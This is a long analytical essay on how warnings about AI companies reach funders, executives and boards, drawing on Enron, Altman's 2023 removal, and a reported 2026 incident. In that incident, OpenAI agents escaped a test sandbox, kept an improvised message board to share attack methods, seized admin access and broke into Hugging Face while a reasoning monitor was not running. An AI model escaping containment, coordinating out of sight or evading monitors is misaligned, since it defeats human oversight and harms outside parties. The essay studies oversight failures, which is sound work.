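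As a board member, Karnofsky could raise an employee's concern about OpenAI's leaders with the other directors and vote on it. But directors owe the organization confidentiality, and Karnofsky says he may not freely share what he learned on the board or through his wife. He could therefore do more about a warning inside OpenAI than an ordinary funder could, but less to alert other funders. An employee with a concern also had to consider that Karnofsky lived with two of their colleagues.

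The conflict changed in 2021, after the Amodeis had left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, with Daniela as president. Karnofsky, by then her husband, gave up his seat on OpenAI's board that year. She has held equity in both companies. He later said that she had pledged 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and none of her OpenAI shares. He also said he regularly disclosed the conflict at the start of meetings and might stay out of some work because of it. He joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. He was still on the board of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, in March 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *Coefficient Giving*.

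Karnofsky objects that people often infer his opinions from his marriage and have been wrong more than once. He may well judge such matters fairly, but an Anthropic employee deciding whether to warn Coefficient Giving about the company's leaders cannot check this beforehand and may expect the warning to reach the president's household. An OpenAI employee may fear appearing to help a competitor. A funder can reduce both fears by naming someone without such ties to receive warnings and promising that directors with conflicts of interest will not see them.

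Investors with large stakes have a strong reason to support a company's leader. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, Microsoft offered him a job within three days. The board had said little about its reasons, so Microsoft had little evidence to weigh against an investment of about $13 billion.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that emerged from OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, may become the funder with the greatest conflict of interest. Its roughly $130 billion in assets is largely a 26% stake in the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, and some philanthropic leaders doubt its independence. If a warning became public and lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.3 billion on paper, more than 30 times its recent $40.5 million round of grants. A nonprofit that depends on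 those grants would have reason to hesitate before passing on such a warning.

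## Warnings to company executives

An executive who receives a warning can order the company to change course the same day, whereas a funder can only press for the change. Executives are also easy for employees to approach, because writing to them breaks no confidentiality agreement.

This route is weak because the executive often made the decision the warning criticizes. An executive who set a release date, for example, would have to admit a mistake to agree with the warning, and then explain the delay to investors and customers. The delay would certainly hurt the company, and immediately, while the harm described in the warning may never happen, and much of it would fall on other people.

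Suppose that better monitoring would prevent an accident but delay a release, at a cost of $50 million. The accident would do $1 billion of damage, of which the company would bear a fifth. The delay is worthwhile for society as a whole if the chance of an accident is above 5%, but for the company only if it is above 25%. An executive who believes the warning and puts the risk at 15% would still reject the delay, because the company's expected loss is only $30 million, even though the total expected damage is $150 million, three times the cost of the delay.

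### The emails and the signals before the breach

In 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with a request that could slow a release. According to The New York Times, which viewed the messages, the employees thought monitoring was too weak to show how advanced the newest models were or to keep them secure. The executives cited the release schedule in reply, and the employees said that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards.

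凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation, reports that staff had already spent months raising concerns about testing. They had also asked whether the company's everyday security software had flaws. The two employees said OpenAI ignored such questions or acted too slowly.

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told AsiaOne that staff had warned top leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive technical information with relative ease. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann responded that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security program identifying risks and responding decisively. The company also said it keeps much of its most sensitive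 work in separate, restricted storage.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Staff had seen signs of trouble for more than six weeks, according to OpenAI's August 26 technical report. The "agents" in the table are copies of the models working through tasks on their own.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
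| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Testing and training continued |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to agents that were using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
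| July 19 | An alert flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI | Investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day, a week after the break-in had ended |

The agents regained internet access on July 8, one day after the tests resumed, and the break-in ran from July 11 to July 13.

Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet. Some employees certainly knew, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. So they repaired the damaged service without knowing that agents had been using it to share attack methods. The repair happened to wipe the message board, and the agents built another within days.

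The emails reached people with power, who put the schedule first. But what the internal team saw in May apparently never reached the people deciding in July whether to restart the tests. A rule about whom to tell might have helped in the second case, though a stronger argument would not have.

OpenAI's analysis supports the two employees on the main point. The company had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it was not running on the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because engineers had already improved the software using what they learned from the incident. Alerts also help only if staff act on them, and staff who received one on June 27 let the test continue.

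Describing its failure in the technical report, the company wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its shorter public summary, published the same day, it wrote "should" instead of "could". It also acknowledged in the summary weaknesses in how staff had escalated early warning signs.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's most useful new rule makes responders justify continuing an activity after the monitoring software raises one of its most severe alerts. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. On June 27, by contrast, the test went on because nobody thought stopping it was necessary. The company also promised clearer rules about which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

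These rules cover misbehavior that a monitor or an employee has detected. The two employees instead complained that the monitoring was too weak to detect misbehavior. An email like theirs could still end up with an executive who has a release date to meet.

The company also accepted delays that were probably far longer than the monitoring its employees had wanted would have caused. Besides the pause in training, it put its largest planned run on hold. In August, according to AsiaOne, a senior executive moved a quarter of the engineers who run its production systems to security work. In late September, OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns, according to 凤凰网. However, the executives who answered the employees' emails had to weigh a certain delay against a possible accident, and they may have heard many other warnings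 that came to nothing.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company was improving its safety practices but needed to move faster. He also said it acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers report. Two groups of researchers described a slower response. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into the company's systems, and OpenAI at first questioned its methods. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, disparaged the firm's efforts in a shared Slack channel. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

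In September a team from the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's ChatGPT conversations. Patrick Wardle, one of its analysts, said the report sat in the official program for such flaws until he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI. They responded promptly, and the company fixed the flaw. Personal contacts worked better than the official channel, but not everyone who finds a flaw has them.

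A written warning can matter even after executives have rejected it. On August 4, attorneys general from 15 states sent OpenAI a demand to preserve evidence. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) covers all concerns, complaints and recommendations about additional safeguards in model testing, including more human monitoring. The two employees' emails fit that description closely, and the public learned of them eight weeks later. An executive who expects investigators to read a warning one day has a reason to answer it properly, but may also prefer that employees raise concerns in person rather than in writing.

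### Sherron Watkins and Enron

The energy company Enron responded to its best-known internal warning with a formal investigation, which found no reason to go further. The warning came from Sherron Watkins, a vice president who worked for the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. In the summer of 2001 she realized that Enron was hiding losses through deals with partnerships that Fastow ran. The entities meant to cover the losses depended heavily on Enron's own shares, so they could not pay if the share price fell.

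Jeffrey Skilling resigned as chief executive on August 14. The next day, Watkins sent an unsigned letter to Kenneth Lay, the chairman, who was taking over Skilling's job. "I am incredibly nervous that we will implode in a wave of accounting scandals," she wrote. She then identified herself, and on August 22 she met Lay and gave him a longer memo. In it, she recommended an investigation by independent lawyers and accountants, and advised against using Vinson & Elkins, Enron's main outside law firm, because it had worked on some of the deals.

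Lay and Enron's general counsel, James Derrick, chose Vinson & Elkins anyway. A special committee of Enron's board, led by the law school dean William Powers, reported in February 2002 that both men had seen the drawback but thought a firm that knew the deals could complete a preliminary review quickly. Under the agreed terms, the lawyers would not second-guess the accounting advice of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, or analyze each transaction in detail. These terms excluded Watkins's central claim, that the accounting was wrong, from the review.

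The lawyers interviewed eight Enron officers, including Fastow, and two Andersen partners. They later spoke to Watkins. On October 15 they reported that the facts did not warrant a wider investigation by independent lawyers and auditors, though they warned of "bad cosmetics" and a serious risk of lawsuits and bad publicity. The next day Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million. It filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

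The Powers committee concluded that the review's scope and process had largely predetermined its result. Vinson & Elkins said it had done the limited review its client requested, and Lay said he had taken Watkins's concerns seriously. A jury convicted Lay of fraud in 2006, but he died before he could appeal, and a judge vacated the conviction. Watkins told Congress in 2002 that she believed Skilling and Fastow had deceived Lay, in which case the narrow review failed him too.

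Watkins kept a job at Enron, although she testified that Fastow had wanted her fired and had seized her computer. Two days after her meeting with Lay, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins sent Enron advice on the risks of firing her. He noted that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers.

### How a review neutralizes a warning

Lay listened to Watkins and promised an inquiry, which gave her a reason to wait instead of going to the board or the authorities. Enron's executives did not have to suppress her memo. Watkins had asked whether the accounting was honest, but the lawyers had to decide only whether her information justified a bigger investigation, taking Andersen's approval as given. They put that question mostly to people who had arranged or approved the deals. They reported almost eight weeks after Watkins met Lay, giving him a letter from a respected firm that appeared to settle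 the matter.

When lawyers write that a narrow review found nothing wrong, their letter is much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a complaint has an even chance of being justified, and any review wrongly confirms 5% of unjustified complaints. If a thorough review confirms 90% of justified complaints, a clean result lowers the chance that the complaint is justified from 50% to about 10%. If a narrow review confirms only 20% of them, a clean result lowers it only to about 46%. The executive learns little from the narrow review, but the next employee with the same worry will hear that lawyers have already looked into it.

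This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. A preliminary review is cheaper than a full one, a familiar law firm works faster than a new one, and managers naturally ask the people who know the deals. Each choice is defensible on its own, but together they made it unlikely that anyone would contradict Fastow.

When employees raised the alarm about the safety of the tests, OpenAI's executives, as the Times describes them, treated it as a question of whether the models would be ready on time. The answer to that question was obvious, and the employees were in no position to dispute the release date.

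Someone who writes a warning can make this harder by stating the exact question to be answered, a deadline, and who should not investigate. Watkins did part of this when she named the law firm that had a conflict of interest, but Lay overruled her. Her advice might have carried more weight if a director had received a copy.

### When employees made OpenAI's president back down

Executives do sometimes give way to their staff. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly withdrew his support from Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections) that campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter regulation of AI. He and his wife had promised it a total of $50 million, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*.

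*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to report on the dispute that followed. On June 1, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of a blog post about the company's views on AI policy and politics. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the end of September, Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give the super PAC a second $25 million. He called the matter "so much of a distraction".

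The victory was only partial, since half of the promised money was not affected and the congressional elections were only five weeks away. It is also hard to tell how much credit employees deserve. Lovely credits them, while Yildirim describes an intense backlash without limiting it to OpenAI's staff. A donor criticized by several groups may not know which group's criticism was decisive.

Still, the employees got further than the two who had written about monitoring, and there are several possible reasons.

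Employees are safer when many of them object together. If executives were prepared to punish two objectors, two people who objected by email could both expect to be punished, but each of 200 people objecting in a Slack channel would face a 1% chance. Executives would also find it much harder to replace a whole department than two disappointed engineers. And a long discussion shows that a concern is widespread, while two emails may reflect the views of only two people.

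An executive can leave an email unanswered without anyone else knowing, but a question in a busy channel is harder to ignore because everyone can see that it has had no reply. Each objection also shows the next person that others agree, which makes them less tempted to wait for somebody else to speak. The donations were already public, so employees could discuss them without revealing a secret.

The subject of the warnings may have mattered most. Any employee could form an opinion about a political donation, but few could judge whether a particular test had enough monitoring. Giving way also saved Brockman $25 million and did not require OpenAI to postpone anything, whereas the employees who wrote about monitoring were asking executives to risk a release date.

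Because the two cases differ in all these respects, comparing them cannot show which difference was decisive. Two other events suggest that a warning can succeed even when acting on it would cost the company money. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and OpenAI used the word "pacing" when it described its pause in training that August. However, the breach was reason enough for a pause, so the petition may have added little. The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra also came after researchers raised concerns, and it had a real commercial cost.

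By then, executives had seen the danger for themselves and had more to lose. State officials were asking for documents, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. In the calculation above, if the company expected to bear three-fifths of the damage instead of one-fifth, the risk at which it would accept the delay would fall from 25% to just over 8%. Similar warnings can therefore fail one month and succeed a few months later, even if the employees' arguments are no better.

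Posting every safety concern in a large Slack channel would be a poor solution. A dishonest colleague could learn from a detailed message where the gap in monitoring is. Outsiders might read it too, since the flaw Hacktron found could have given them access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Several people can raise a concern together more safely by signing one restricted report and asking for a written answer that all of them can see.

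### Internal reporting policies

A reporting policy is supposed to give an employee who raises a concern alone some of the protection they would have in a group. It needs to specify who receives a report, whether the reporter can stay anonymous, who can reconsider a rejected report, and what the board learns.

For a long time outsiders could not compare these terms, because as of summer 2025 only OpenAI had published its full policy. Companies in other industries, such as the chip-equipment maker ASML and the steel producer Tata Steel, routinely publish theirs.

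| | OpenAI | Anthropic, in its safety policy of October 2024 | California's legal minimum since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report | Official internal channels, including an "integrity hotline" | The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the safety policy | An internal channel that the company runs |
| Anonymity | Available through the hotline | Available | Required |
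| If the report concerns the person in charge | The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety separately | The report can go to one or more directors | Accused officers and directors do not receive it |
| What the board learns | The committee oversees safety and security practices | Regular updates on substantial cases and overall trends | A summary of reports every quarter |

Anthropic's document was a safety policy with a few sentences on reporting, which covered only breaches of the policy itself. An employee worried about a danger the policy did not mention would have needed another channel.

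None of the terms in the table clearly gives an employee a right of appeal when an honest executive considers a warning and rejects it. Anthropic's route to the directors was for reports about the responsible officer's conduct, and a decision to keep to a schedule may not count as misconduct. California's monthly updates keep the reporter informed but give no one else the power to intervene. The two OpenAI employees would have needed a right of appeal, because they had already reached executives easily and anonymity would not have changed the answer they received.

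Many employees also know little about the channels they have. AIWI interviewed current and former employees of leading AI companies and found that many did not know, understand or trust their employer's system. One said they were poorly informed about the procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. In a small team, asking about the whistleblowing policy can reveal that someone is thinking of using it. If the policy is on a public website, employees can read it without asking.

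Another insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for making a report, but did not expect to be fired. A ban on retaliation works best against punishments that leave evidence, such as dismissal. It is much harder to prove that a manager stopped inviting someone to meetings or gave an interesting project to a colleague.

AIWI did not say how many people it had interviewed, and insiders who talk to a whistleblower organization may be unusually distrustful of their employers. AIWI also had a fairly good impression of at least one company's system. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wrote that, until their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, which suggests a more open company than the interviews do. Their account fits well with the emails, whose senders were willing to speak but did not get what they asked for.

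In the same month, AIWI's founder argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) that those dismissals show the danger of letting them do so. But even under strong outside regulation, companies would still handle most warnings first. According to figures AIWI cites from the SEC's whistleblower program, about three-quarters of award recipients had initially tried to resolve the problem inside their organization. Awards go to people whose reports led to penalties, so the figure does not show how often internal reports succeed.

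AIWI has asked the companies to publish data on how their reporting systems perform, as well as their policies. As of that summer, none of the leading AI companies had done so. Useful figures would include how many reports a company received, how long it took to answer them, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who made them later complained of retaliation. Employees could then estimate how likely a report is to achieve something and how likely they are to be punished for it, instead of having to rely on what they have heard happened to the last person who complained.

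## Warnings to the board

If the chief executive has rejected a warning or is its subject, an employee can still take it to the board. But most directors have other jobs, meet only a few times a year and read papers that management has prepared.

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's board comes from sworn testimony in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder, brought against the company and Sam Altman. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former director, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She was used to the board "not being very informed about things" and concluded that Altman did not want to help it oversee him (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that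 Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the board had "voiced extreme concern". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people there foresaw its success, so not telling the board may have seemed minor at the time.

Directors who hear of no problems cannot easily tell whether there are none or whether they haven't been told. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious safety problem. A candid chief executive would tell the board about it 90% of the time, and a secretive one 20% of the time. If the board hears nothing, the chance that there is a problem is about 2% under the candid executive and 17% under the secretive one, though the directors would see the same board papers in either case.

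A warning about the chief executive therefore has to reach directors by another route, usually through a senior colleague who knows them but normally works for the chief executive too.

### What the law requires of directors

Many large US companies, including OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have decided what directors must do about warnings. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, which concerned a health-care company accused of paying doctors for referrals, a judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning of serious problems. *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) turned this into a two-part test. Directors breach their duty if they make no attempt to create such a system, or if they have one and consciously ignore what they learn from it, including "red flags".

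Directors are liable only if they knew they were failing in their duty, not if they were merely careless. This is so hard to prove that the judge in *Caremark* called the claim possibly the most difficult in corporate law to win. Courts dismissed most of these lawsuits early until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and did not require managers to report on food safety, although the court considered it "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream. Boeing's directors later settled a similar case about aircraft safety for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

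The same reasoning suggests that an AI company's board should have its own information about the safety of the company's models. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge also held that executives must report upward any red flags in their own areas. A head of security who learns of a grave danger may therefore have a duty to report it.

These duties give limited help to an employee with a warning. The law requires directors to respond in good faith, but they may still reach the wrong answer, so a board that hires lawyers, listens to them and rejects a sound warning has almost certainly met this duty. Judges also apply the duty mainly to breaches of law, which leaves out much of the dishonesty that colleagues complain about. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, but the employee who gave the warning cannot do so as an employee. In 2023 OpenAI's board governed a nonprofit without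 shareholders, so enforcing its duties was mostly up to state attorneys general.

### The memo about Altman

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, apparently took her complaints to Altman first. In a document dated September 30, 2022, she wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was creating chaos, and asked him to bring concerns about her work directly to her, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). She later shared complaints and screenshots with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was also chief scientist and a board member.

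Sutskever said in a deposition (sworn questioning before trial) that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not proposed it because it was not feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

He waited because of the vote count. OpenAI had nine directors at the start of 2023, and the four who eventually voted to remove Altman would have been a minority. After three directors left during the year, the four were a majority of the remaining six. The other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, so if any of the four had refused, they would have been one vote short.

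That fall Sutskever talked to the three independent directors: Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. He responded with a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He believed the board should dismiss Altman. He also sent a critical memo about Brockman.

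Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also feared a leak. The precautions protected him and Murati, but prevented Altman from correcting any mistakes in the memo before the directors decided.

Sutskever's memo probably contained some errors. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and he had not checked several of the stories she told him. For example, he wrote that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told him this, citing a conversation with another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, has publicly denied that it fired Altman and says it asked him to choose between Y Combinator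 and OpenAI.

In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to two senior researchers, but he doesn't know whether they did. When asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him. He now thinks "secondhand knowledge is an invitation for further investigation".

The 52-page memo's claims came from far fewer witnesses than its length suggests. Its screenshots were better than hearsay, though, because they preserved what people actually wrote. The directors also had concerns from their own experience, about the launch of ChatGPT and about Altman not telling them that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. The company says he held the fund only as a temporary legal arrangement and had no financial interest in it.

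### What Murati heard about a safety review

One accusation concerned both safety and honesty. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior executive responsible for legal matters.

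Murati knew first-hand what Altman had told her, and she could find out from Kwon that it was wrong, but she could not observe whether Altman knew that. He might have lied, misunderstood a lawyer, or misremembered an earlier conversation.

The story became less clear as it passed from her to others. Sutskever devoted a section of the memo to it, relying on her screenshots and without talking to Kwon. He admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider article on the trial, reports that McCauley testified that the false statement was about a launch in India. The directors' concern about India seems to have been a separate one. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4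 there among the red flags that led to Altman's removal. McCauley or the reporter may have merged the two episodes.

### Five days in November

On November 16, 2023, the four directors signed a document that removed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. The announcement the next day gave one reason, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but no examples. The board had told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, minutes before the announcement.

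Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the directors expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of the plan. They prevented this by keeping the plan secret, but that also kept them from finding out what the staff would do. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on a later interview with Murati. She signed first, and Sutskever also signed.

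The signatures are a poor measure of how many employees trusted Altman. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who later left over what she saw as OpenAI's fading commitment to safety, testified that she signed because she thought Microsoft would care even less about it. Sutskever said he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Employees also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Because the letter was about whether the company would survive, an employee could believe the whole memo and still sign.

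The directors never gave the staff a reason strong enough to outweigh that fear. On Sunday they wrote that Altman's "lack of transparency" had prevented them from supervising the company, but again they gave no example. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that they felt unable to reveal how much of their evidence had come from Murati. They protected her by keeping her role confidential, but lost their best chance of convincing her colleagues.

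Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced them. She said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realizing "that she was the wind". Murati replied that the process was neither trustworthy nor transparent and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Murati had asked the directors for a fuller justification. In June 2026 she said the company would probably have disintegrated if she had not acted quickly.

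The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the directors mistakenly took Murati's complaints to mean that she wanted Altman removed. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that she wanted him to remain chief executive. Sutskever did want him removed. A board that receives a complaint about a leader should ask the person complaining what they want done and whether they would defend that decision to their colleagues.

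The directors' own motives also came under suspicion. In October 2023, Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported asking her to leave the board, which he discussed with Altman. The weekend after the firing, directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever opposed it, did not know which side had suggested it, and said the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. The proposal still gave anyone who thought the directors favored a competitor another reason to distrust their judgment of Altman.

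Altman returned after five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

### The WilmerHale review and Altman's reply

Taylor and Summers oversaw an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not a full report. According to the summary, the former directors acted in good faith and within their discretion, but on a short timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

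The last finding, that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, leaves open whether the board had good reason to remove him. The summary doesn't address individual claims, such as what Altman told Murati about the safety review, so readers cannot tell which parts of the memo WilmerHale found accurate. The finding about product safety conflicts less with the directors' testimony than it seems to. They complained mainly that they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety, and did not claim that a particular model was too dangerous to release.

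The board announced its full confidence in Altman and Brockman. Toner and McCauley responded that deception and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable. When Toner gave more details on a podcast two months later, Taylor said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the matter, and he cited the review's conclusions. Zilis told the court she worried most that the investigators had not told the public what had really happened.

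The review's independence is open to some doubt. *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* describes text messages in which Altman, Taylor and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed who would sit on a new board while Altman was out. Altman answered that he needed reassurance before he could come back, and that the old board had made the appointments and rehired him. He called the episode a "failure in governance". Sutskever said he had no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence.

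On the witness stand, Altman said, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and described a breakdown of trust and "misunderstandings" that he felt bad about, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer said people Altman did business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say so.

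Each of the main witnesses had an interest in how people would see these events.

| Witness | Main testimony | Interests and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" | Relied heavily on Murati; leads another AI company, but owns a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion |
| Murati | Altman was sometimes deceptive and undermined her, but she wanted him to stay | Leads another AI company; helped bring him back |
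| Toner | A pattern of problems with candor and resistance to oversight | Lost her seat when Altman returned |
| McCauley | A "toxic culture of lying" | Lost her seat; knew some episodes only second-hand |
| Altman | He did not intend to deceive the board | His reputation and position were at stake |

*Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (Reuters, 2026) gives the figure for Sutskever's stake. The stake makes his testimony somewhat more credible, because he could lose a great deal of money by damaging OpenAI. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) includes McCauley's phrase. When Musk's lawyer put it to Altman, Altman said he was not aware of the accusation in those words.

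### What the verdict decided

Musk had accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly by turning the nonprofit into a business. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours, the jury found that he had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal what he called a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

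Altman's honesty was central to Musk's case. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* quotes Musk's lawyer telling jurors that the defendants could not win if the jury didn't believe Altman. OpenAI won without the jurors having to decide whether they believed Altman. Even a verdict on the merits would have been about the nonprofit's money and mission, not whether the directors were right to fire Altman.

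The trial was useful mainly for its evidence. Murati and Sutskever had said little in public about their part in the firing, and the trial made them answer questions under oath. But their answers came two and a half years too late for the colleagues who had needed them while following the directors' case against Altman in November 2023.

### Nathan Labenz and Leopold Aschenbrenner

Directors had received warnings about hazards before the crisis. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur and podcast host, tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI in the fall of 2022. He later said that the model would help with almost any harmful request, and that he could easily get around the safeguards in an early version that had them. He also said the testing program seemed too small and poorly guided for such a powerful model. After consulting friends who worked on AI safety, he contacted a director.

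Labenz wrote in an account published in November 2023 that the director had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Labenz had been using it for two months. The director later told Labenz that OpenAI had accused him of being indiscreet, and the company removed Labenz from the program.

OpenAI appears to have given no detailed public account of why it dropped Labenz. He heard that the reason was confidentiality, and he had discussed the model with outsiders. OpenAI has described much more safety work than Labenz could see. It spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, and more than 50 outside experts tested the model. Labenz has said the release went better than he had feared. His alarm about the unfinished model may have been justified even though he did not know what the company planned to do next.

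In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling future, more powerful AI, wrote a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. He says he first shared it with colleagues and some of the leadership, and sent it to a couple of board members only after a serious security incident. He says he was then told that the leadership was unhappy he had gone to the board, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning.

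OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers after removing what he thought was sensitive, which he describes as normal practice at the time. He also says the company told him the security memo was a major reason it fired him instead of giving him another warning. An OpenAI spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, denied this, telling The New York Times that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of the company's security, and said OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. If both sides mean the same incident, they disagree about whether it came before his memo.

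In each case, the disagreement over confidentiality makes it hard to know whether the company punished the person who gave the warning. But both accounts suggest that directors took the matter to management. This is natural, since executives can answer technical questions that a director cannot, but it also takes the warning to the people it criticizes and may reveal who sent it. A director who could call an outside expert, or spend an afternoon testing the model alone, would learn something before revealing that anyone had complained.

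OpenAI has since added more safety expertise to its board. Jeremy Kolter, a machine-learning professor, joined in August 2024 and chairs the Safety and Security Committee, to which the three dismissed researchers addressed their letter in October 2026. Two months before the Hugging Face breach, he testified that he had not seen OpenAI put profit ahead of safety, though he could speak only about his own time there.

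### Tyler Shultz and Theranos

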